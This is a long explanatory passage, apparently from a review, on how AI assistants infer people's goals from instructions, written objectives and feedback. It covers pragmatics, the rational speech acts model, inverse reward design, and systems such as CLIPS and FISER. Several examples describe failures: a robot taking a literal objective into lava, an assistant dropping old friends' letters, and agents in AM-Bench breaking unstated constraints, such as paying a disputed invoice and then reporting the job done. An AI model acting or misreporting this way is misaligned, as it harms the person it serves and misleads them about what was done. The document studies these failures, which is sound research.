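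| Proxy reward (a written objective) | Every objective the designer could have written | The robot's behaviour under that objective in the training environment | No other objective would have led to better behaviour there |
| Language | Every instruction she could have given | A random pick from the trajectories that fit the words | No other instruction would have had a better average result |

Suppose the woman sends the robot across the park to post a letter, and as it nears the pond she calls out, "Do not go into the water." The robot could obey by walking round the pond or by standing still. A robot that only checks which trajectories fit her words has no reason to prefer one to the other. Jeon and colleagues argue that standing still would be a mistake, because if she had wanted that, she would have said so.

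Suppose walking round is worth 2 and standing still 0 if she wants the letter posted, and the reverse if she wants the robot to wait. She can say either "Do not go into the water" or "Stay where you are". The first sentence grounds to an even mix of walking round and standing still, so it is worth 1 in both cases. The second grounds to standing still, so it is worth 0 if she wants the letter posted and 2 if she wants the robot to wait. Under the formula, with β = 1 and equal odds beforehand, hearing the first sentence raises the probability that she wants the letter posted from 0.5 to 0.73. If "Stay where you are" hadn't been in the choice set, the robot would have learned nothing about whether to move. Jeon and colleagues note that this version of their formula is equivalent to the rational speech acts model, a standard account of how listeners infer meaning from a speaker's choice of words.

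In the last row of the table, the assistant picks at random among the trajectories that fit an instruction. "Deal with my correspondence" fits a great many, including some in which the assistant drops the speaker's old friends. A speaker who expected a random pick would use those words only if she didn't much mind any of the outcomes, so the formula tends to treat a broad instruction as evidence that she would accept a wide range of outcomes. People who expect the listener to use some sense don't have to word their instructions so carefully, and for them this evidence is weaker than the formula suggests.

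### A written objective as evidence

Engineers often give a robot a written reward function to maximize. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed that the robot should treat even this function as evidence about what the engineer wants. Jeon and colleagues later included the idea in their scheme as the proxy reward.

In the 2017 example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot to reach a target. She expects it to cross lawns and dirt paths, so she writes an objective that rewards speed and penalizes grass. Then the robot comes to lava, which she never thought about. If it follows the written objective, it may drive into the lava.

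Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that Alice has a particular training environment in mind, M̃. She is more likely to write an objective if a robot that followed it *in that environment* would do what she really wants. Let w* be the true weights on the features, w̃ the weights she writes down, and φ(ξ) the features of trajectory ξ, such as the number of steps on grass. Then

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w* · φ(ξ)]),

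where ξ comes from the robot's behaviour in M̃ under the objective w̃.

Two candidates for w* might differ only in their weight on lava, which is 0 in one and −10 in the other. M̃ contains no lava, so any objective Alice might write leads to equally good behaviour under both candidates. The likelihoods are therefore the same, and after applying Bayes' rule the robot is as unsure about lava as it was before, even though Alice wrote a zero beside "lava". Similarly, if the woman writes rules for her post in a month when no solicitor has written to her, those rules are poor evidence of what she wants done with a solicitor's letter.

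A robot that is unsure of the reward can still enter the lava if it maximizes expected reward, because it then behaves as though the average of the candidate weights were correct. This is the difficulty Russell raised about fixed objectives. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot sample candidate weights and plan for the worst of them. They tested this on grid maps where lava covered 5% of the test environment and was absent from training. Robots that took the written objective literally entered the lava much more often than robots that treated it as evidence. The method also helped when the robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 raw numbers for each square. Both kinds of robot did worse when Alice had defined her objective on the output of a terrain classifier. The literal robots did worse because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target. The others had a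 harder inference to make, because the behaviour they inferred from now depended on the classifier's labels, which are not a linear function of the raw numbers.

A robot that plans for the worst case also avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who give this example, expected that the robot would make better use of its uncertainty by asking the designer further questions.

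Jeon and colleagues combined three kinds of feedback to teach a robot arm to trade off efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table. The designer first wrote a reward function that worked in two training environments, but many other reward functions were consistent with that choice, and some produced bad paths elsewhere. The designer then improved one of the robot's paths and answered one comparison, after which every reward function still consistent with the feedback gave the right path in all four environments.

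The robot combines signals like these by multiplying their likelihoods, each with its own β. This is correct only if the signals are independent once the reward function is fixed. If the woman presses the off button and shouts "Stop!" in the same moment of alarm, multiplying would count her alarm twice. Independence also fails when she can choose which kind of signal to give, because that choice is also evidence about the reward. Jeon and colleagues call it a *meta-choice*.

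### What the formula takes for granted

Jeon and colleagues ran their experiments with simulated people who chose by the formula, so the results can't show that real people choose that way. The designer also needs a value for β. Ghosal and colleagues report that earlier work usually set it to 1 or a rule-of-thumb value, and they suggest measuring it by asking people to give feedback on a reward function the robot already knows.

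The assistant must also know the choice set. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explicitly assumes that the robot knows which objectives the designer could have written and how she expected it to behave under each. For demonstrations, *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) objects that the set may be infinite. No one could list every sentence a woman might have used about her post, and she can have considered only a few. If the assistant works from the wrong list, it can reach a wrong answer with confidence.

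The grounding is no easier to obtain. Jeon and colleagues call learning which trajectories fit a sentence a key difficulty. When someone says "deal with my correspondence", much of what the assistant is trying to find out is whether the words cover writing to old friends, but the formula can't be applied until a grounding has settled that. The trajectories must also record everything the person might care about, including who picked the card in the birthday card example.

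Finally, the formula assumes that she made her choice with this reward in mind. She may have pressed the off button only because she was on the telephone and the shredder was loud. Or she may have thought the bundle held her mother's letters when it held old gas bills. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) addresses such false beliefs by modelling people's beliefs alongside their goals. In its simulations, this method recovers the same reward function from two people who share goals but choose differently because their beliefs differ. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more generally that inferring people's values accurately will require richer models of how their choices fall short of the best one. Jeon and colleagues themselves warn that a robot with a false model of the person may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

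## Pragmatic listeners: inferring goals from the choice of words

The robot in the park learned something from the woman not saying "Stay where you are". People make inferences like this all the time. Philosophers and linguists were studying them, in the field of *pragmatics*, long before anyone wanted a robot to make them.

### Grice's cooperative speaker

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, imagines someone asking how a friend is getting on in his job at a bank and being told that he's doing quite well, likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The hearer may well conclude from the last remark that the friend is the sort of person to give in to temptation, though the speaker didn't say so. Grice called this kind of implied meaning an *implicature*. In a more everyday example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* entry, people who hear "Could you close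 the door?" usually close it instead of answering "Yes".

Grice explained these inferences by treating conversation as a joint undertaking. Under his *cooperative principle*, each speaker contributes what the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. He sorted the more specific expectations, which he called maxims, into four groups:

- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
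- Quality: don't say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Hearers assume the speaker is following the maxims and look for a meaning that makes her words fit them. The remark about prison would be irrelevant unless prison were a real possibility.

Grice stated the maxims as if people talked only to exchange information. He called this too narrow and wanted the scheme to cover talk that directs what others do, which would include instructions. He also saw counterparts to the maxims outside conversation. For example, someone who is mending a car and needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. But he found "Be relevant" extremely hard to spell out. He wanted to show that following the maxims is rational, not just a habit people learn as children, and he doubted he could do this until he understood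 relevance better.

### Three layers of reasoning

*Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) turned part of Grice's account into a formula, and *Knowledge and Implicature* (Goodman and Stuhlmüller, 2013) extended it. In the resulting *rational speech acts* model, a listener reasons about a speaker who is reasoning about a simpler listener. Let θ stand for what the speaker has in mind and u for the words she uses. The sign ∝ means the numbers on the right still need rescaling to add up to one.

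The *literal listener* uses only the conventional meaning of the words. He rules out whatever they don't fit and spreads his belief evenly over the rest:

L₀(θ | u) ∝ 1 if u fits θ, and 0 if it doesn't.

The speaker wants this listener to arrive at θ, and she prefers words that cost her little effort:

S₁(u | θ) ∝ exp(β · [ln L₀(θ | u) − cost(u)]).

The *pragmatic listener* considers how likely she would be to choose u for each θ, and applies Bayes' rule:

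L₁(θ | u) ∝ S₁(u | θ) · P(θ).

The speaker's formula is the one used in reward-rational choice, with the same β but a different score. The logarithm is 0 when the literal listener would be certain of θ and falls without limit as his probability of θ approaches 0, so the speaker never uses words that don't fit. Frank and Goodman set β to 1 and gave all words the same cost. Their speaker therefore picks each fitting word with probability inversely proportional to the number of things it could refer to, which makes her favour specific words.

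Suppose the woman has an overflowing inbox and tells her assistant, "Clear out some of it." She wants either the newsletters gone or everything gone, and the assistant thinks these equally likely. Her words fit both wishes, because clearing everything also clears some of it. She could have said "Clear everything", which fits only the wish to have everything gone. The two sentences cost her the same. With β = 1, the calculation runs as follows:

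1. From "Clear out some of it", a literal listener gives each wish a probability of 0.5. From "Clear everything", he is certain that she wants everything gone.
2. If she wants only the newsletters gone, "Clear out some of it" is the only sentence that fits, so she uses it with probability 1.
3. If she wants everything gone, the two sentences have weights of 0.5 and 1, so she uses "Clear out some of it" with probability 0.5 / 1.5 ≈ 0.33.
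4. On hearing "Clear out some of it", the pragmatic listener therefore puts 1 / (1 + 0.33) = 0.75 on "newsletters only".

With β = 4, the weight of 0.5 becomes 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06. A woman who wanted everything gone would hardly ever use the vague sentence, so the probability of "newsletters only" rises to 0.94. Even as β approaches 0, that probability stays at 0.67 or above, because a careless speaker in this model still uses only sentences that fit her goal.

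The result depends heavily on what else she could have said. If she could also say "Clear out the newsletters" at the same cost, she would have a more precise way to ask for only the newsletters to go, too, and the probability would fall back to 0.5 for every value of β. Linguists call this the symmetry problem. One solution is to assume that naming the newsletters takes her more effort. With β = 1 and an extra cost of 0.69, the probability rises to 0.60. Goodman and Stuhlmüller leave open how listeners settle on the alternatives and assume only that some set exists. An assistant needs an actual set, and adding one sensible sentence to it can change the answer.

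The result also depends on what the assistant believed beforehand. If it had thought it four times as likely that she wanted everything gone, the original two-sentence calculation with β = 1 would give "newsletters only" a probability of 0.43. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026), which applies the model to alerts that an AI system gives a person under time pressure, notes more generally that the same message can be clear to a listener with a strong prior and leave another listener uncertain. A speaker who relies on the listener's prior has to estimate what the listener already knows.

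### Shapes, letters and a barrier

Frank and Goodman tested their formula with sets of three objects that differed in features such as colour and shape. If the set is a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, someone who hears "blue" should lean towards the blue square, because a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle". One group of participants bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object. Another group heard a word and bet on the object. A third group learned only that the speaker had used a word they didn't know, so their bets measured which objects stood out regardless of the word. The formula's predictions correlated with the first group's bets at 0.98 and with the second group's at 0.99.

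Those correlations partly reflect easy cases, in which the word fits only one object or rules an object out. When Frank and Goodman removed the listener predictions of 0 and 100, the correlation dropped to 0.87. Later experiments compared the model with a listener who uses only literal meanings and prior salience. Participants in these one-off online games showed only modest signs of pragmatic reasoning.

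Goodman and Stuhlmüller varied what the speaker knew but kept her words the same, which made their test harder to pass by accident. Their 50 participants read, for instance, that letters to Laura's company almost always contain checks, and that three letters came today. Laura then calls to say that some of the letters have checks inside. If she has opened all three, "some" should imply "not all". If she has opened only one or two, she may not be able to say anything more precise without going beyond her evidence, which Grice would describe as a clash between the maxims of Quantity and Quality.

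Participants divided $100 among the possible numbers of checks. When Laura had opened every letter, they bet much less on three checks than on two. When she had opened only one or two, that gap disappeared. In a second experiment, with another 50 people, Laura stated a number of checks. If she had opened two letters and reported one check, participants bet less on three checks than on one but, as the model had predicted, didn't clearly prefer one to two. Across both experiments, the average bets correlated with the model's predictions at 0.96. Goodman and Stuhlmüller had tuned two of the model's parameters to the same data and dropped trials in which participants doubted the premise about what Laura knew. The correlation was about as high when they kept every trial.

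If the woman has scrolled through only the first page of her inbox when she asks the assistant to clear out some of it, the assistant can infer little from her words about the pages she hasn't seen. An assistant that takes "some" to mean "not everything" is assuming that she knew what the whole inbox contained.

People also choose words with the division of labour in mind. In *The role of joint utility and pragmatic reasoning in cooperative communication*, Yun, Stacy and Gao (2021) had students guide a partner across a grid to a target by naming one feature, such as "circle". In the simpler trials, the most useful word also fitted a second item. Students used that word 91% of the time when a barrier made the second item awkward for the partner to reach, so that the student would naturally fetch it, and 77% of the time when the barrier was on their own side. A rational speech acts model adapted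 to the task showed the opposite pattern, using the word 0% of the time in the first case and 17.5% in the second, because it factored in the risk that the partner would go to the awkward item. The students expected their partner to know whose job each item was. Only 21 students remained after exclusions, and harder trials showed no clear effect on the choice of words. Still, a woman who tells an assistant "Answer everything" may likewise expect it to know that she will answer her sister's letters herself.

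*Looking forward* (2025), an assessment of linguistic theory, judges that models built from these layers reproduce a wide range of pragmatic phenomena, though not all of them elegantly.

### Being understood and getting what one wants

Jeon and colleagues claim, but don't prove, that for language, reward-rational choice is equivalent to the rational speech acts model. The two have the same structure but score sentences differently. The rational speech acts model scores a sentence by how likely a literal listener is to arrive at the right meaning, while reward-rational choice scores it by how much the literal listener's *behaviour* would please the speaker on average.

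If the woman in the inbox example gets a reward of 1 when the assistant clears what she wants cleared and 0 when it doesn't, reward-rational choice puts a probability of 0.62 on "newsletters only" when β = 1 and 0.88 when β = 4. These figures are lower than the earlier 0.75 and 0.94 because a misleading sentence now lowers her reward by only one point, whereas the logarithm made it infinitely bad. No other choice of rewards would make the two models match exactly. To stop her ever saying "Clear everything" when she wants only the newsletters gone, clearing everything would have to be infinitely bad. But a literal listener who hears "Clear out some of it" clears everything half the time, so that sentence would be infinitely bad too. The models agree exactly only if the designer replaces average reward with the logarithm.

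Scoring by reward has an advantage for an assistant because it accounts for how bad a misunderstanding would be. To a speaker who cares only about being informative, confusing two newsletters is as bad as losing ten years of letters, if the literal listener is equally likely to make either mistake.

### Instructions and descriptions

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, based their theory on a speaker who wants the listener to earn as much reward as possible. They had introduced this speaker in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (2021). In the signalling games that the philosopher David Lewis studied, exactly one action earns a reward, so the speaker only has to identify it. When every action is worth something, the speaker has to decide which facts would help the listener most. This gives a possible answer to Grice's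 problem of what makes a remark relevant, namely that it leads the listener to better choices. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) uses the same speaker to judge answers to "why?" questions, and stresses that the choices can be very abstract.

*Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022) compares speakers to engineers who write objectives for robots. Choosing a sentence for a listener in a known situation is the same problem as choosing a proxy reward for a known training environment. But a speaker can also think about situations that haven't come up yet and mention things that aren't there, such as poisonous mushrooms.

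Sumers and colleagues worked the theory out with mushrooms. A guide and a tourist come to a patch with three mushrooms, and the tourist will pick one. There are nine kinds, from three colours and three textures. Green adds 2 points and blue takes away 2, spots add 1 and stripes take away 1, and red and solid count for nothing. The guide knows all this and the tourist doesn't. She can use one of two kinds of sentence:

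- An *instruction* names a kind of mushroom. A literal tourist takes it if it's in the patch and otherwise picks at random.
- A *description* gives the value of one feature, such as "Blue is worth −2". A literal tourist rules out every reward function that conflicts with this. He then usually, but not always, takes the mushroom that looks best to him on average.

The *horizon*, H, is the number of choices the tourist will make on the strength of that one sentence. With H = 1 the guide is beside him for his only choice. With a large H he spends most of the trip alone, in patches she can't foresee. The guide's score for a sentence is

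U(u) = (1/H) · U_now(u) + (1 − 1/H) · U_later(u),

where U_now is the tourist's expected reward in the patch in front of them and U_later is his average over all 84 possible patches.

Take a patch with a spotted red mushroom (+1), a striped red one (−1) and a solid blue one (−2). Working through the formulas for a literal tourist gives these scores:

| What the guide says | This patch (H = 1) | Average later patch | H = 2 | H = 4 |
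| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| "Spotted is worth +1" | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| "Green is worth +2" | −0.67 | 1.28 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

If this is the tourist's only patch, the guide should tell him which mushroom to take. If he'll visit three more, she should tell him about green mushrooms, even though this patch has none and he will choose at random here. An order to take the spotted red mushroom works badly later because only a third of patches have one, and the order gives him no guidance in the others.

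Sumers and colleagues simulated a nearly perfect guide in all 84 patches and found the same shift. A guide limited to instructions earned the tourist the highest possible average, 1.75, at a horizon of one, while a guide limited to descriptions did much better at long horizons. Descriptions nearly matched instructions even at a horizon of one, because a single feature often identifies the best of three mushrooms. With more mushrooms in each patch, this became harder, and instructions did better relative to descriptions.

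A pragmatic tourist can use this in reverse. Knowing the horizon and the patch, s, he applies

L₁(θ | u, s, H) ∝ S₁(u | θ, s, H) · P(θ),

where θ is now a full set of feature values. If he doesn't know the horizon, he adds up the right-hand side over the possible values of H, weighting each by its probability. The kind of sentence then gives him a clue to the horizon. An order suggests that the guide was thinking mainly about this patch, and a description suggests that she expected him to go on alone, so he can judge how far to generalize from what she told him.

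### What the guides did

To test this, Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 people online to play the guide and kept the 99 who passed the comprehension and attention checks. Each advised 28 tourists, which gave 2,772 utterances. The participants could see each tourist's first patch and knew whether zero, one or three more would follow. They chose an instruction or a description from menus and never learned how the tourist did.

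Nearly all participants used both instructions and descriptions. They favoured instructions when the tourist had only one patch to visit and descriptions when he had more, as the theory predicted. Sumers and colleagues then gave the sentences to different simulated listeners and measured how much reward each would earn on average across all possible patches. They also let each listener learn from experience over 25 further choices and recorded its *regret*, the total reward lost by not always taking the best mushroom available.

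| Listener | Average future reward | Regret after 25 choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learns alone, with no advice | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows the true horizon | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers the horizon | 0.94 | 9.55 |

The listener that inferred the horizon earned the most future reward, even more than the one that was given it. Sumers and colleagues attribute this to the participants, who didn't follow the theory exactly even when the experiment fixed the horizon for them. In such cases, a listener with a fixed horizon relies too heavily on the theory. The listener that was given the horizon did better on regret, though, probably because the other started with more uncertainty. Both differences are too small to support strong conclusions. The difference between literal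 and pragmatic listeners is more reliable. Sumers and colleagues chose β = 3 because it worked best on these same utterances, but the last two listeners in the table earned at least 0.85 with any whole-number β from 1 to 10.

The participants almost always chose the true value, contrary to one of the predictions, that a guide who cares only about the tourist's reward should exaggerate. In the patch above, "Spotted is worth +2" is false, but it raises the tourist's expected reward from 0.77 to 0.99 because he becomes surer of taking the spotted mushroom. It would also help him in later patches.

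The guides' honesty hurt the pragmatic listener, which expected exaggeration and understatement. When a guide told it that spotted was worth +1, it still treated +2 as quite plausible. Compared with literal reading, inferring the horizon and the rewards together gained 0.42 on each instruction and lost 0.07 on each description. These figures imply that a listener that reasoned about instructions but took descriptions literally would have averaged between 0.97 and 0.98, more than any listener in the table. Sumers and colleagues concluded that their speaker model lacked a concern for truth. *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, a later paper by Sumers, Ho and colleagues, models a speaker who cares about both what the listener believes and what the listener does.

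### Orders for one occasion

A single order is therefore weak evidence about what to do when nobody is there to give another. Suppose the woman is going through the post with her assistant and says of a furniture catalogue, "Bin that one." The assistant thinks there is a 30% chance that she wants no catalogues at all. She might give this order with probability 0.8 if she wants none, and with probability 0.7 if she has merely seen enough of this one, so the order raises the assistant's estimate only to 33%. If she had instead said "I never read catalogues", which she might say with probability 0.2 if she wants none but only 0.01 if she has merely seen enough of this one, the estimate would have risen to 90%.

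A listener that treats such an order as permanent can keep passing up better options. In the mushroom data, 57% of participants' instructions named a kind of mushroom that wasn't the best overall, although it may have been the best in that patch. In the regret test, the literal listener went on taking the named kind whenever it appeared. If a guide had once said "Take solid green", the listener passed over spotted green mushrooms even after its own experience showed that they were probably worth more.

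An order is still useful as evidence, though. The pragmatic listener gained so much on instructions because it drew some conclusions about colour and texture from them, while the literal listener had no information to use once the named mushroom was missing. Assuming that every order was meant for one patch reduced future reward more than assuming it was meant for four. Generalizing too far in the mushroom game loses a few points at worst, but an assistant that generalizes too far from an order about one friend's letter may do harm that the woman can't easily undo. Researchers had already warned that it is safer not to assume that a person is trying to teach.

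"From now on, you deal with my correspondence" doesn't fit this scheme well. It is an instruction, but "from now on" gives it a very long horizon, and a speaker in Sumers and colleagues' model would have described what she likes instead. The assistant must handle months of letters she hasn't seen, without a description of what she likes. A single remark, such as "I like to answer my friends myself", would probably help it more than a month of orders about particular letters.

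## Systems that infer goals from instructions

In the mushroom experiment, guides picked their sentences from menus and listeners chose one mushroom at a time, whereas people who direct an assistant use their own words and often want several things done in order. Researchers have since built systems that apply pragmatic models to such instructions, first to infer which actions the speaker meant and later to infer what she wanted.

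### Choosing a route by how a person would describe it

Fried, Andreas and Klein (2017), in *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions*, added pragmatic inference to neural networks that follow directions. One task was set in virtual hallways with patterned floors and some furniture. The directions "walk along the blue carpet and you pass two objects" fit both a short route and a longer one that ended at a sofa. An ordinary network took the longer route, but the pragmatic system stopped earlier because a speaker who wanted it at the sofa could more easily have said "go to the sofa".

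The system uses networks of two kinds. A listener network proposes 40 sequences of actions that might fit the directions. A speaker network, which learned from the same human data in reverse, then estimates how likely a person would be to describe each sequence in those words. Writing d for the directions and a for a sequence of actions, the system picks the sequence with the highest value of

P_speaker(d | a)^λ · P_listener(a | d)^(1 − λ),

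where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the speaker network counts. In the rational speech acts model, the designer has to list the sentences the speaker could have used. Here the speaker network assigns a probability to any string of words, so nobody has to write the list.

For single-sentence directions, the system reached the right place 71.6% of the time, up from 68.4% for the listener networks alone. For longer directions, where one early mistake can ruin the rest, accuracy rose from 24.8% to 34.1%. In three other tasks, the gains were 2.3 points for mixing liquids in beakers, 1.8 for moving figures and zero for arranging shapes. To check whether the gains came just from using more networks, Fried and colleagues compared ten listeners and ten speakers with twenty listeners. The combination did better in all four tasks, though by only half a point with the shapes.

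This system works out which route the speaker had in mind and follows it, without learning anything about why she wanted to go there.

### A traveller's standing preferences

Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, tried to learn the speaker's reasons as well. In their example, someone tells a booking agent, "I'd like the JetBlue flight", and that flight is expensive. Her words suggest that she chose it for the airline, and she may still prefer to pay less. An agent that considered only which flight she chose might conclude that she likes expensive JetBlue flights.

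Their model assumes that a speaker sometimes words a request to pick out a flight and sometimes to describe her tastes:

P(u | θ, M) = α · P_action(u | θ, M) + (1 − α) · P_reward(u | θ).

Here θ is a set of weights on features such as price and airline, and M is the set of flights on offer. P_action is the chance that she would use the words u to point to her best flight in M. P_reward is the chance that she would use them to describe her tastes, regardless of which flights are on offer. Lin and colleagues call α her nearsightedness and set it to 0.5. It has much the same role as 1/H in the mushroom theory.

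Suppose the JetBlue flight is also the earliest, and the agent thinks it equally likely that she cares about the airline or about leaving early. She wants the same flight either way, so P_action is the same in both cases, say 0.40. Suppose P_reward is 0.30 if she cares about the airline and 0.02 if she cares about leaving early. An agent that used only P_action would learn nothing about which she cares about, while one that used only P_reward would become 94% sure that it is the airline. Under the combined model, the probabilities are 0.35 and 0.21, so the agent would be about 63% sure that it is the airline. It is less sure because she may have named the airline only to identify the flight.

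To test the model, Lin and colleagues had pairs of online workers play a booking game. One player received a hidden set of eight weights and described the best of three flights. In later rounds, the partner could guess the best flight or ask for another description, and earned more by guessing correctly without asking. The players produced 2,568 utterances in 813 games. The researchers gave the models the utterances from 91 of these games and had them pick the best flight from each of 1,000 new sets of three. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

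| Model | Best flight chosen in new sets |
| --- | --- |
| Uses only the flight she asked for | 52.8% |
| Uses only her words as a description of her tastes | 57.8% |
| Uses both | 59.1% |
| Knows three of the eight weights exactly and nothing else | 60.2% |

Most of the improvement came from treating people's words as a description of their preferences. The words helped most at the start, because people mentioned their strongest preferences first and then tended to repeat them. But the flights they asked for kept providing new information about the other features.

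An agent that is wrong about two flights in five isn't ready to book unsupervised, and this test was fairly easy. It used the 91 highest-scoring games, in which the players had understood each other best. The speakers were also given their preferences as numbers, so they had no doubts about what they wanted.

### Watching and listening at once

People often give instructions while they are doing something, and what they are doing helps explain the instruction. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues studied this with a maze of locked doors, coloured keys and four gems in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023). A person and a robot work together to get one gem, and an outside observer has to guess which. In one maze the person says, "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" She could reach the green gem without help, and the red gem is nearer the red door, so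 she probably wants the yellow or the blue one.

Before anyone had moved, participants who read the instruction gave the true gem an average probability of 0.51, compared with 0.23 for those who didn't. Ying and colleagues' Bayesian model gave it 0.64 with the instruction and 0.25 without. By the end of the sequence all four figures were above 0.9, so the instruction mostly helped observers reach the answer sooner. The model's guesses correlated with people's at 0.97 when both had the instruction. But Ying and colleagues wrote all 20 instructions themselves, and they noticed that the model could go wrong if the person stood idle for a few extra steps.

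### CLIPS step by step

The same group then put the assistant in the observer's position. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built a system called CLIPS, which approximately solves an assistance game in which the principal can speak. It works as follows:

1. *A joint plan.* For each possible goal, CLIPS assumes that the principal has planned for both players. A planner estimates the cost of reaching the goal after each possible action, and the Boltzmann rule makes cheaper actions more probable.
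2. *An utterance model.* When the principal speaks, CLIPS assumes that she is summarizing part of this plan. It runs the plan forward, keeps the notable actions, such as handing over a key, and turns a few of them into a formal command. A language model then estimates how likely she would be to express that command in the words she used.
3. *Inference over goals.* CLIPS combines her words and her actions by Bayes' rule:

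   P(g, π | evidence) ∝ P(g, π) · Πₜ P(uₜ | sₜ, π) · P(aₜᴴ | sₜ, π),

   where g is a goal, π a joint plan, sₜ the state at step t, uₜ what she says (possibly nothing) and aₜᴴ what she does.
4. *A helpful action.* CLIPS averages the cost of each of its own possible actions over the goals and plans, weighted by their probabilities, and takes the cheapest.

The formula in step 3 leaves out the assistant's own past actions. If it included them, an assistant that had been standing still could treat its idleness as part of the woman's plan and conclude that her goal required no help. Similarly, an assistant that has never opened her bills shouldn't take this as a sign that she wants to handle them herself.

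CLIPS can correct incomplete instructions. When the principal asks for one red key but needs two to reach the red gem, CLIPS brings both. If she asks it to open a red door and there are two, it opens the one that leads to both gems she might want. In a household simulator, she puts three plates on the table and asks for the forks and knives, and the assistant has to work out that she wants three of each.

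Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested it on 30 problems in the maze. In the table, precision is the share of the assistant's help that was right, and recall is the share of the right help that the assistant gave.

| | Probability given to the true goal | Precision | Recall | Correlation with raters' choice of help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Human raters | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 | – |
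| CLIPS with words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| CLIPS with actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Literal follower | – | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.11 |

The literal follower has no figure for goal inference because it doesn't infer goals. It carries out the command in the most efficient way that fits the words, and its plans were about 1.5 times as long as CLIPS's. The 100 human raters each judged 15 problems. CLIPS's beliefs about the goal had a correlation of 0.93 with the raters' average judgments, compared with 0.85 for a typical rater. On 25 household problems, CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 when it used only words.

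The comparison with GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, is weak evidence about current language models. GPT-4V received only the last frame of an animation that the raters watched in full, and it had no planner. CLIPS also had an advantage because the simulated principal's joint planning largely matched its built-in assumptions.

CLIPS checks every possible goal, which is feasible with four gems but, as its designers acknowledge, not with a very large number of goals and plans. It also cannot ask questions. Its shortcut in step 4 treats all uncertainty as if it would disappear after the next action, so the calculation gives no value to learning more. Russell's machine with a single averaged objective had the same defect.

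### Working out the intention before planning

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions*, replaced the explicit list of plans with a small neural network. In their test, a text simulation of a household, someone tidying a room says to a robot, "Could you pass that from the sofa?" If she has been putting books into a box, she probably wants a book. Their method, FISER, makes the network predict what she wants from the robot before predicting the robot's actions. An optional earlier stage predicts which part of her larger plan she needs help with, such as getting all the books into the box.

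The problems have four levels. At level 1 the request is clear. At level 2 the robot has to use what she did earlier, and at level 3 it also has to consider her wording. For example, if the only coat in the room is on the sofa and there are books everywhere, "from the sofa" would be redundant for the coat, so she probably means a book. At level 4 the evidence doesn't settle the matter. These are the percentages of problems solved:

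| Level | People | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo with FISER | Small network | Small network with FISER | The same with the plan stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 72 | 80 | 78 | 89 | 72 |
| 2 | 80 | 16 | 36 | 55 | 74 | 74 |
| 3 | 40 | 5 | 18 | 36 | 52 | 52 |
| 4 | 30 | 9 | 17 | 38 | 43 | 51 |

Inferring the intention first helped the small network at every level. This step explains only part of GPT-4 Turbo's improvement, because a prompt with more background knowledge but without the step already solved 82%, 25%, 13% and 9% at the four levels. The plan stage helped when the request was most ambiguous and hurt when it was clear. The small network did better than people at levels 3 and 4, probably because it had trained on the simulated person's habits, which the human participants had to guess.

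### What newer language models infer

Language models have improved a good deal since GPT-4 Turbo. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), GPT, Claude and Gemini models built structures from instructions that sometimes left out a detail. When the speaker was Pragmatic Pia, who expects the listener to fill such gaps from context, the models did so in 98%, 92.4% and 88.8% of cases respectively, without examples or advice. When the speaker was Literal Lisa, the same inferences often led to errors. The models still favoured what the context made plausible, although their actions became noisier. They could evidently infer an unstated detail, but were worse at detecting when a speaker didn't want them to.

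A system like CLIPS needs a language model to predict what a speaker would say, which is a different skill from understanding her. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) compares the two skills by giving models the same items in both roles. In one task, the model either judges whether a conclusion follows from some statements or supplies the missing word that makes it follow. Researchers are also extending the rational speech acts model to figurative language. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) cites one such framework, (RSA)², which takes the speaker's rhetorical strategy into account. An assistant would need something similar to interpret "Burn the lot" if the woman said it about her inbox.

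*AM-Bench* (2026) tests agents on longer tasks, giving them each task in a complete version and in six others where the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. Agents were less likely to complete the task when the goal was unclear. Unclear constraints mostly didn't affect completion, but agents complied with fewer of those constraints. The second result may be more worrying for someone who delegates her post. If the woman forgets to mention that she is disputing the plumber's invoice, an assistant can pay it and report the job done.

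### Assistance games at scale

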